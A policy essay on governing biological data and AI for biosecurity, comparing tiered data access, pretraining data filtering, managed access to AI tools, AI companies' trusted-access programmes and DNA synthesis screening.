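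Elena may not be able to take her model with her. The proposal would bar the export of weights from models trained on the most hazardous data. For other models, it suggests safety tests before export and conditions on later use. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that anyone who shares a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should do so securely, because open release would defeat the purpose of restricting the data. Elena could still publish her method, but other scientists might have to use the model through a controlled service.

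### The experience of dbGaP and *All of Us*

The NIH already uses both parts of Elena's route, but in separate systems. Its genetic archive, dbGaP, uses committee review, and its health research programme, *All of Us*, provides a closed workbench.

The committees at dbGaP can take months to decide on a request for data. Such a delay is a nuisance for a study of inherited disease, but it could lead to deaths if it holds up a vaccine project. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary or obscure, or seem intended to block lines of research that officials dislike. Scientists who are refused access have little or no way to appeal.

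Sherwood-Randall and colleagues nevertheless call dbGaP a good model and want the NIH to extend its tiers to more of the biological data used to train AI. They like that it sorts data by sensitivity and lets users analyse the riskiest data only in the cloud. They discuss the delays less, but they recommend a standard way to certify trusted researchers and a faster route for accredited academic and medical researchers. Those changes would bring dbGaP closer to *All of Us*.

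For virus data, there is a case for keeping some of the slower, project-by-project review. *All of Us* mainly has to stop patients' records from leaving, and a closed workbench largely prevents that whatever the user is studying. But a dangerous finding about a virus can be short enough for a researcher to memorize and carry out of any facility. In 2012, two research groups reported experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, and one of them had found that five mutations were enough. A committee that reviews each project can ask why a researcher wants such information before granting access, which is not possible if people are vetted only once.

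The ban on taking models out is also easier to justify for viruses than for patient data. At *All of Us*, it guards against models that have memorised patients' data, so it would be harder to justify if engineers could reduce memorisation enough. A virus model that had memorised nothing could still predict which mutations are dangerous, because its developers trained it to do so.

BDL-3 would require both approval of each use and confinement to a facility, so it could have the delays of dbGaP as well as the inconvenience of *All of Us*. This is a good reason to keep the tier small. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012) describes the office that controls access to an international collection of cancer genomes. It argues that restrictions on genomic data should be exceptional and that policymakers should treat them with caution.

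### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, made up of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would write the rules that assign data to tiers and revisit them regularly. The process would begin before an experiment does:

1. The lead scientist classifies the planned data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
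2. A committee at the institution or in the region reviews the classification by a fixed deadline.
3. The Board itself, or a smaller panel of its members, reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment.
4. A scientist who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

The design responds to specific failures in earlier research rules. Under US policy on dual-use experiments, scientists must judge whether they "reasonably anticipated" that their work would make a pathogen more infectious. Bloomfield and colleagues object that non-experts cannot apply such a vague test consistently, and they want the Board to name particular virus families, traits and quantities of data instead. Their own tiers are not yet that specific. The definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something, the same wording they criticise in the US policy. They admit that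 much work remains before anyone could apply the categories objectively.

The Board would be independent because the NIH funds more basic research than any other organization in the world and also writes many of the rules on it, and because it often leaves enforcement to committees at the institutions it funds. Under the new plan, local committees could still do most of the reviewing, but an outside body would write their rules and take the hardest cases.

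Guaranteed deadlines are meant to prevent the waits that users of dbGaP complain about. Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how many days a reviewer should get or what should happen when one is late. A recent case suggests that a rule for late reviews matters. An executive order of May 2025 gave the White House science office 120 days to revise the policy on risky biological research, but according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the office had still not published the revision when they wrote in August 2026. Automatically approving requests when reviewers miss the deadline would give it some force for BDL-1 data, but would be reckless for BDL-4 data, where an automatic appeal might work better.

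The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well. The NIH's biosafety guidelines and US policy on dual-use research apply only to institutions that take NIH grants. Pannu says officials have no general legal power to enter a private laboratory and find out what pathogen research it does. The main exception is a federal programme that registers laboratories handling listed microbes and toxins, such as anthrax. Congress would have to pass a law to close this gap in oversight.

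If Congress does not act soon, the NIH could start by attaching conditions to its grants. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss this route alongside a mandatory federal regime in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. There are precedents for the NIH acting first, as it developed rules for research on human subjects and for genetic engineering before legislators did. But grant conditions would not cover companies that pay for their own virus experiments, and the NIH would again be overseeing the scientists it funds.

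As of August 2026, the United States had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. Members of the House and Senate had introduced legislation that June to designate biological data a strategic national resource, but that designation would not determine who should be allowed to use the data.

Supporters of tiered access also disagree about who should run the facilities. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a central federal office to store biological data and manage access to it. Pannu prefers that universities or large research collaborations build the facilities to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with the ones that governments set up. A central office could help bring scattered data together. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) lists scattered data among the main weaknesses of American biotechnology and proposes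 managed access as part of the solution. But if the central office were slow, it would delay everyone who needed the data.

### Cost, computing and other countries

Secure facilities are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate the total cost. They want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees covering part of the running costs. If the fees are too high for a small laboratory, it loses access to the data even though the rules entitle it to apply.

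Providing the computing power to train AI on sensitive data is harder. Scientists use OpenSAFELY and similar facilities to analyse sensitive records at scale without taking copies, but these facilities were not designed for large AI training runs. Such runs would need special computer clusters or a deal with a large cloud company. A deal could be quicker, but some cloud companies also develop biological AI. Google, for example, would be hosting data that its own laboratory, DeepMind, might want to use, so the contract would have to keep the data separate from DeepMind.

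A modest facility could still be useful. With enough funding, it could supply the computing that AlphaFold 2 needed. Researchers could also bring in an open-weight model trained on unrestricted data and fine-tune it on the restricted data, which usually takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. The fine-tuned copy would stay inside the facility.

A good secure platform might attract scientists who would otherwise resent it. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that AI researchers want their data and computing in one place, and at present separate laboratories often hold the data. If the platform had better data and faster machines than Elena's department, she would have a reason to use it besides the law. If it were slow and short of processors, she might study a different virus or move to a country with looser rules.

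Anyone can download an open dataset from abroad, so a single country that publishes BDL-4 data can defeat every other country's controls on it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. These countries don't all have to act at once, however. According to Rozenshtein and colleagues, most of the data in the higher tiers comes from the United States, so American rules would cover much of it from the start.

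Pannu also thinks that rival governments have a common interest in restricting dangerous data. A pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state because it cannot be aimed and would also infect the state's own people unless the government had vaccinated them first, which others would probably notice. She is more worried about terrorist groups and individuals, and China has as much reason as the United States to keep such data away from them.

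Another American proposal, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, treats biological datasets as strategic assets. It calls for federal reviews of foreign access to high-risk datasets and asks the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some training data. Such measures might slow a rival state, but they would also encourage it to build its own collection and give it little reason to accept shared rules. A system designed to preserve an American lead would probably turn away a properly vetted virologist in Shanghai, even though a system designed to stop terrorists would admit her.

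## Whether withholding data keeps a harmful ability out of a model

Vetting users and building secure facilities is worthwhile only if a model trained without the restricted data lacks the dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as an assumption. They expect a model to gain abilities closely related to its training data, so it would need human virus sequences, for example, to predict or generate realistic ones. The assumption fails if a model can learn the dangerous ability from other data.

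The best test is to train two models with the same design and amount of computing, one with the data and one without, and compare their scores on the unwanted ability and on everything else. Training models from scratch is expensive, so few such tests are public, and those that are used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Protein and DNA models

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Before training ESM3-open, a version anyone can download, Hayes, Rao and colleagues removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled those of viruses or of organisms on a US government list of dangerous microbes and toxins (supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025). They also trained a matching model on the unfiltered data with the same amount of computing.

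One of their tests used experiments in which scientists had changed proteins one amino acid at a time and measured how well each version worked. The models ranked the changes without seeing the measurements. Spearman's correlation then shows how closely the two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a change's place in the model's ranking and its place in the measured one, and n is the number of changes. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Another test scored predicted protein structures from 0 to 1.

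| Test | Trained with virus data | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Without the virus data, ESM3-open ranked viral mutations about as well as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which has no information about specific protein families. Its structure predictions suffered much less. The filter barely affected performance outside virology, but it made the model less useful to virologists, since vaccine designers also want to know which mutations a virus can tolerate. The unfiltered version wasn't especially good at ranking viral mutations either. An older statistical method did better on viral proteins, so filtering ESM3-open did not make the ability unavailable.

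The evidence from Evo 2 is weaker. Its developers left viruses of animals, plants and fungi out of the training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found no correlation between the model's predictions and the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses, though it was competitive with leading protein models on human and bacterial proteins. But they did not report results from a version trained with the excluded viruses, so nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if it had been trained on them.

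It might still have done badly, because viruses are hard even for models that train on them. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, hid some of the amino acids in each protein and asked models to fill them in. They scored the answers by perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid at hidden position i, and n is the number of hidden positions. A model that is always certain and right scores 1, and one that guesses evenly among the 20 amino acids scores 20. ESMC, a related model that did train on viruses, had a median score of 3.2 on proteins from cellular life and 15.3 on viral proteins, partly because the usual training data has about 119 groups of cellular proteins for every viral group. Poor performance on viral proteins therefore proves little about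 a filter without an unfiltered model for comparison.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared protein models trained on a standard set of sequences with models trained on filtered versions of it, at several sizes between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed every viral protein along with its close relatives from other organisms, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

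Removing all viral proteins from training made more difference in larger models, although one might expect them to generalise better and so work around the gap in their data. Maiwald and colleagues found that the correlation with measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered ones. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering made no significant difference to the viral correlation in the three smallest models, which predicted these effects poorly even without filtering.

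The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the drop in the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had got worse. For the family that includes influenza, the score for predicting mutation effects fell by just 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviral sequences, and in general the filter reduced performance most on the families that the models had learned best. It may seem ineffective for other viruses only because this kind of model is not yet good at predicting them.

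Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. They also used only one model design, ESM-2, which does worse on viral proteins than some other protein models. More importantly, they measured performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and there is no benchmark yet for inferring one from the other. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results have the same limitation. Later training on the missing data can also restore some of the ability that filtering removed.

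### Language models

Protein databases usually label viral sequences as viral. But general-purpose models learn from web pages, books and papers, where dangerous information may be one paragraph in a long document, so a developer has to find it before removing it.

Researchers at Anthropic used a classifier, a small model that gave each document a score for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents with high scores and trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report the results on a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its multiple-choice questions ask for facts that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%.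 Measured against guessing, the filtered model kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

of the original ability, and Chen and colleagues therefore describe the result as a 33% reduction. That is correct, but the unfiltered model was less than nine points above guessing to begin with, so the experiment says little about a model that knows the subject well. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores went up or down depending on how strict the filter was.

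In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training.

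Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice version, though still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not appear to reduce general abilities outside biology.

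The filtered models also withstood further training on related text for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as readily as the unfiltered one, because filtering removes memorised knowledge but leaves a model able to use what it reads. If the information is easy to find online, a model with a search tool can find it, though so can a person without the model. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit for developers of closed models, who could leave sensitive knowledge out of a model and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

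O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a filter can remove knowledge more selectively. The models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities clearly, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Instead of discarding whole documents, they removed individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than removing documents. Their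 largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. As with the protein models, filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

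These tests show that a language model can lack a body of knowledge and still be useful, but not that filtering would stop an attack. WMDP tests factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. The model in which Rathi and Radford suppressed medical knowledge was never dangerous.

### Can anyone define the risky data in advance?

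The National Academies doubts that anyone can define risky data in advance. Without a definition, the only option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. It adds that withholding that much is impractical because the best AI systems train on all the data available.

This argument assumes that data determines what a model can do, because excluding data could hardly hinder research if models did just as well without it. The dispute is about whether anyone can remove the harmful abilities without also removing the useful ones.

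Newer evidence on the size of the exclusion goes against the National Academies. Maiwald and colleagues' narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the entries in the protein database, and their broadest removed 4.8%, about 42 times as many. In models with 650 million parameters, the broad filter raised the average error on viral sequences by only 1.6 times as much as the narrow one. Neither filter noticeably worsened predictions for other proteins. A small exclusion can have a large effect if it covers the right category, although the broad filter's advantage grew with model size.

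The evidence better supports the National Academies' point about separating harm from benefit within a category. None of these experiments removed the ability to make a virus worse while keeping the ability to design a vaccine against it. The ESM3 filter lowered a score that people pursuing either goal would want to be high. Harmful text is also hard to define. Anthropic's most accurate classifier on test documents written by an AI model was too expensive to run on everything. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on their chosen filter, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suggest that the real documents differed from the artificial ones, and that a short written definition missed some of what makes a document harmful.

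Supporters of restriction can reply that functional data is easier to define than text or sequences. A laboratory knows before it starts an experiment whether it will measure how well variants of a human virus escape antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect functional data to matter most, because so much happens inside cells and bodies that a genome alone is a poor guide to how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people.

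Bloomfield and colleagues concede that sequences may substitute for laboratory measurements, which would make withholding the measurements less effective. The initial training of Maiwald and colleagues' models included no laboratory measurements, yet the larger unfiltered models could partly predict which mutations a viral protein would tolerate.

So far, sequence data can only partly replace functional data. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* tested predictions about mutations in proteins from several viruses. Scores learned from sequences were somewhat useful for predicting whether a mutated virus would remain viable, but a related score was less useful for predicting whether it would escape the immune system. Adding laboratory measurements improved some of the models. These results give some support to the view that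 functional data adds information that sequences lack, at least for traits such as immune escape.

The experiments described here withheld sequences, which the Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict least. The two strictest tiers mostly cover functional data, and none of the experiments compared a model trained with functional data on viruses to an otherwise identical model trained without it. The evidence is therefore weakest for the most burdensome restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for systematic tests of particular kinds of data, and this comparison should be among the first. Researchers could run it on a harmless virus or on proteins unrelated to disease.

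### A developer's filter and a government's limit

All these experiments simulate a developer leaving certain material out of one model's training set. A government restriction works earlier, by controlling who can obtain the material. Both depend on the claim that withholding data keeps a harmful ability out of a model, but when one developer filters its training data, other developers can still use the material.

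A developer can make its own model worse at virology by leaving out viral data, but a user who wants that ability can choose another model. Bigot and colleagues studied 13 ESM protein models, and ESM3-open was the only one whose developers had left out viral sequences. The others include ESM-2, which is open-weight and among the most widely used protein models. DNA models vary in the same way. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models on viral genomes, divides them into those trained on diverse viruses, those trained only on viruses that infect bacteria, and those trained on no viruses.

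Filtering is also voluntary, and outsiders can rarely check it. OpenAI said in its documentation for an open-weight model released in 2025 that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their data but are "incredibly secretive" about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. A government that relied on these filters would not know how well they worked.

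A legal limit on data would cover developers who don't want to filter their training data. With tiered access, it could still let an approved researcher train a capable model inside a secure facility. If developers instead filter an open-weight model's training data, everyone who downloads the model gets the same poor predictions about viruses, including people who work on vaccines. But a legal limit burdens every scientist who needs the data, even those with no interest in AI, while a filter mainly affects the developer and its users.

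Limits on new data don't cover what is already public, so they work better alongside filtering, with developers filtering what is already online and governments controlling the most dangerous new measurements. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining good data may become the main obstacle for anyone trying to undo a filter. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, although they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data.

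How well a limit would work also depends on whether models can learn the same things from other data. Bigot and colleagues suggest that large models do well on retroviruses because some retroviral proteins have relatives in ordinary cells. If that were the whole explanation, removing viral proteins but keeping their cellular relatives should have done little harm to predictions about retroviruses. When Maiwald and colleagues tried this, those predictions suffered most. When they removed only some families of virus, predictions worsened mainly for those families. Models apparently could not learn much about a missing family from the ones that remained, which Maiwald and colleagues take as encouraging for limits on access to data.

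Those results support limiting data about viruses that models have not yet seen. For a virus whose genome has been online for years, limiting new measurements could slow further improvement but could not remove what models have already learned from the genome.

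## Restricting models, tools and materials instead of data

A government or company can leave data open and instead check people when they use a powerful model, use a tool that designs proteins or genomes, or order synthetic DNA. This would spare many scientists from having to seek permission. For example, someone who downloads virus genomes to trace an outbreak would need permission only if they asked a model for a risky design or tried to build one.

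Castro makes a general argument of this kind in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, published in March 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He urges governments to act against harmful outputs, such as an answer that reveals sensitive personal information, and to leave developers free to train on public data. He writes mainly about personal data on the web. The United States generally lets developers collect this data unless a site's owner puts up technical barriers, while the European Union restricts its use even when it is public. Castro expects such differences to influence where AI development takes place. He would still encourage some limits on training data, by giving legal protection to developers who respect websites' opt-outs and filter out sensitive personal information.

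The argument applies less well to viruses. If a chatbot reveals someone's address, the victim can complain and the company can block the answer, but the first sign that a chatbot has helped someone design a pathogen might be an outbreak. Regulating outputs also requires somebody to monitor them, which nobody can do for an open-weight model on a private computer.

### Managed access to biological AI tools

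The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026) sets out controls on access to tools, which it sorts into four levels of risk. The requirements are lighter for users who send requests to a model on someone else's computers, through an application programming interface (API), than for users who receive the model itself.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
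|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or DNA sequences, not tested in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
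| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to use the tool |

A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help with particular kinds of misuse, such as making a virus more harmful or hiding a dangerous sequence from a DNA synthesis company. The level rises if the tool uses new laboratory data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

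In the lightest check, the host confirms the user's email address or phone number and looks for a link between the user and an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. Users who must give a reason for access also show identification or speak to the host by phone or video, and the host looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If access requires a specific project, the host checks the project's funding documents, asks whether the user's institution supports it, or contacts a colleague who knows about it.

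Elena, the virologist in the earlier example, wanted to build a vaccine-escape model. It would probably be at level 4, because she would train it on new measurements of a human virus. Other scientists could use it through an API after proving who they were and why they needed it. To download it, they would have to document their projects and accept a licence that barred them from passing the model on.

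An API lets the host look for odd patterns of use and refuse suspicious requests, though Carter and Butchello concede that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. It can also widen access, because the host supplies the computing power and the user needs less expertise. A hospital that cannot run a large model itself might be able to use one through an API.

But data still matters when tools are controlled. Carter and Butchello note that a skilled person with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equally good one. If the code and data are public and training is affordable, keeping the weights private achieves little. One of their interviewees described a biological AI tool as simply a condensed form of its training data.

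The checks also cost money and exclude some people. Academic developers may lack the staff to verify users year after year, and the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts. Most journals also expect scientists to publish their tools openly. Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews and a workshop, so a trial is still needed to measure how many dishonest users the checks would catch and how many honest ones they would turn away.

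### The AI companies' trusted-access programmes

Leading AI companies already run similar schemes for their general-purpose models. Anthropic, for example, offers the public Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos is the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can get it. The two products therefore differ mostly in what users are permitted to do.

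Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how classifiers divert everyone else's requests to a less capable model when they involve risky biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, because it is hard to tell good uses from bad. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In August 2026 an update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by allowing more health and educational questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

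Verdict reported Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom are not biologists, so a virologist might trigger the biology safeguards much more often than a programmer.

Biologists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic was developing this access with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. When Anthropic earlier described how it vetted users for exemption from its classifiers, it listed their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter drug companies with valuable secrets.

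The Cyber Verification Program is for security professionals. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code or fix known flaws, but *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns that the classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware or testing whether an attack succeeds. Verified users face fewer of these interruptions. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers. Customers on ordinary paid plans can apply for one, Defense Access, while organisations using the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any of them, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

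OpenAI also has separate access programmes for biology users. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's main models for approved work, such as vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. Applicants must verify their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. They also need channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. If they suspect misuse, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. A separate application covers GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for life sciences research. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

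These companies write the rules, judge the applications and sell the product. OpenAI's terms let it suspend an organisation's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. By contrast, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a Pathogen Data Board that would let scientists appeal to an independent body.

It is also hard to tell how safe trusted-access programmes are. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that developers' tests of biological risk have mostly covered ordinary public release, and have covered trusted access less consistently. Testing these programmes is GovAI's first priority for reform. That seems right, because approved users face fewer safeguards than anyone else outside the company.

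Governments can also intervene at this point, though not always precisely. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including the many the order did not target. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks. It could not have cut off access to an open-weight model this way.

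### Giving defenders a head start

Some of these programmes aim to give defenders powerful models before attackers have anything similar. This suits software well because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maintainers. Once the maintainers have released a fix and users have installed it, an attacker who later gets such a model can no longer exploit that flaw.

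On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's researchers had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers have since fixed it.

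Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but weaker evidence that defenders are safer, because someone still has to fix each flaw and persuade users to install the update.

In biology, a head start helps defenders less, because nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that does not exist yet. Defenders can still improve detection, DNA screening and the methods for making vaccines quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes free access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of such defences. One of the first to receive it was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI also extended access to US government and allied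 partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. The announcement describes what these organisations hope to do but gives no measured results.

### How long a limit on a model lasts

A company's restrictions stop protecting people once someone else offers the same ability without them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

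If an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's cyber abilities six to seven months after its April announcement, anyone could have downloaded that model by October or November. The real delay may be longer, because Mythos Preview was not public and was well ahead of Anthropic's next-best model. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, or 8 to 14 months after the April announcement.

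Restricting one company's model therefore probably delays wide access to its abilities by between three months and a little over a year. This delay can be long enough to fix many software flaws, but it is much less useful against a threat that defenders would need years to prepare for.

None of these estimates measures dangerous biological ability. The delay could be longer in biology if developers of open-weight models filter their training data, or if the best functional data stays private. It could be shorter if someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on good virus data.

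### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A check on DNA orders doesn't depend on which model produced a design, so it can still work after open-weight models catch up. The company selling the DNA checks the customer and compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the sequence looks harmless, good practice is to confirm that the customer belongs to a suitable institution. Carter and Butchello report that if it resembles something dangerous, companies often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Most of the burden therefore falls on the few customers who order worrying sequences.

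AI makes it easier to evade screening that compares sequences. A design tool can rewrite a toxin so that the new protein has a similar shape, and perhaps a similar effect, but a sequence that the screening software doesn't flag. Microsoft researchers tested this in a study published in *Science*. Some of their data and tools could have helped someone evade screening, so Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to release them under tiered access. Fourth Eon and others are trying to screen sequences by their function instead of their similarity to known threats. To do that well, they need to know which changes to a sequence are dangerous, so they would have a legitimate use for restricted data.

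In the United States, screening began as a voluntary industry practice. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how it became the subject of executive action and proposed laws, with support from both parties and from companies that want screening required by law. But she also describes gridlock in Congress and limits on what agencies can legally regulate, and in her account the country has not yet established enforceable national requirements. Among other measures, she recommends using government purchasing to encourage screening. An agency could refuse to buy DNA from companies that do not screen, although those companies could still sell to other customers.

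Hopkins suggests that American rules could also spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell in the US. This might work for large exporters, but it would have little effect on a small company that sells only in its own country.

### Comparing the control points

| What is controlled | Who must comply | Harm covered | What happens once a copy escapes | Cost to legitimate users |
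|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Laboratories that produce it and researchers who request it | Abilities that a model cannot learn from data already online | Anyone who has it can train on it, and nobody can recall it | Applications and secure facilities, for a small number of fields |
| Closed general-purpose model | The company and the customers it vets | Risky requests that its safeguards recognise, in biology, cybersecurity or elsewhere | The company can cancel a stolen password but has no control over stolen weights | Blocked questions, vetting and monitoring |
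| Biological design tool | The developer or host of each tool | Risky predictions and designs from that tool | Users can remove its safeguards and pass it on | Identity checks, which are hardest for people outside established institutions |
| Synthetic DNA order | DNA companies and their customers | Building a pathogen or toxin from ordered DNA, whichever model designed it | A leaked design still has to pass screening, but nobody can recall delivered DNA | Paperwork and delay, mostly for orders that resemble something dangerous |

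DNA screening is relatively inexpensive and still works after a model or dataset leaks. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened orders reliably, the case for restricting data would be much weaker. But screening doesn't prevent cyberattacks or stop someone who already has a sample of a virus, and companies can block only the sequences they recognise as dangerous.

Advocates of data limits therefore want these controls as well. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that data limits make it safer to release a model. Such limits may also reduce the number of new designs that DNA companies fail to recognise. Screening covers risks that data limits cannot, such as an order based on the smallpox genome, which is already public.

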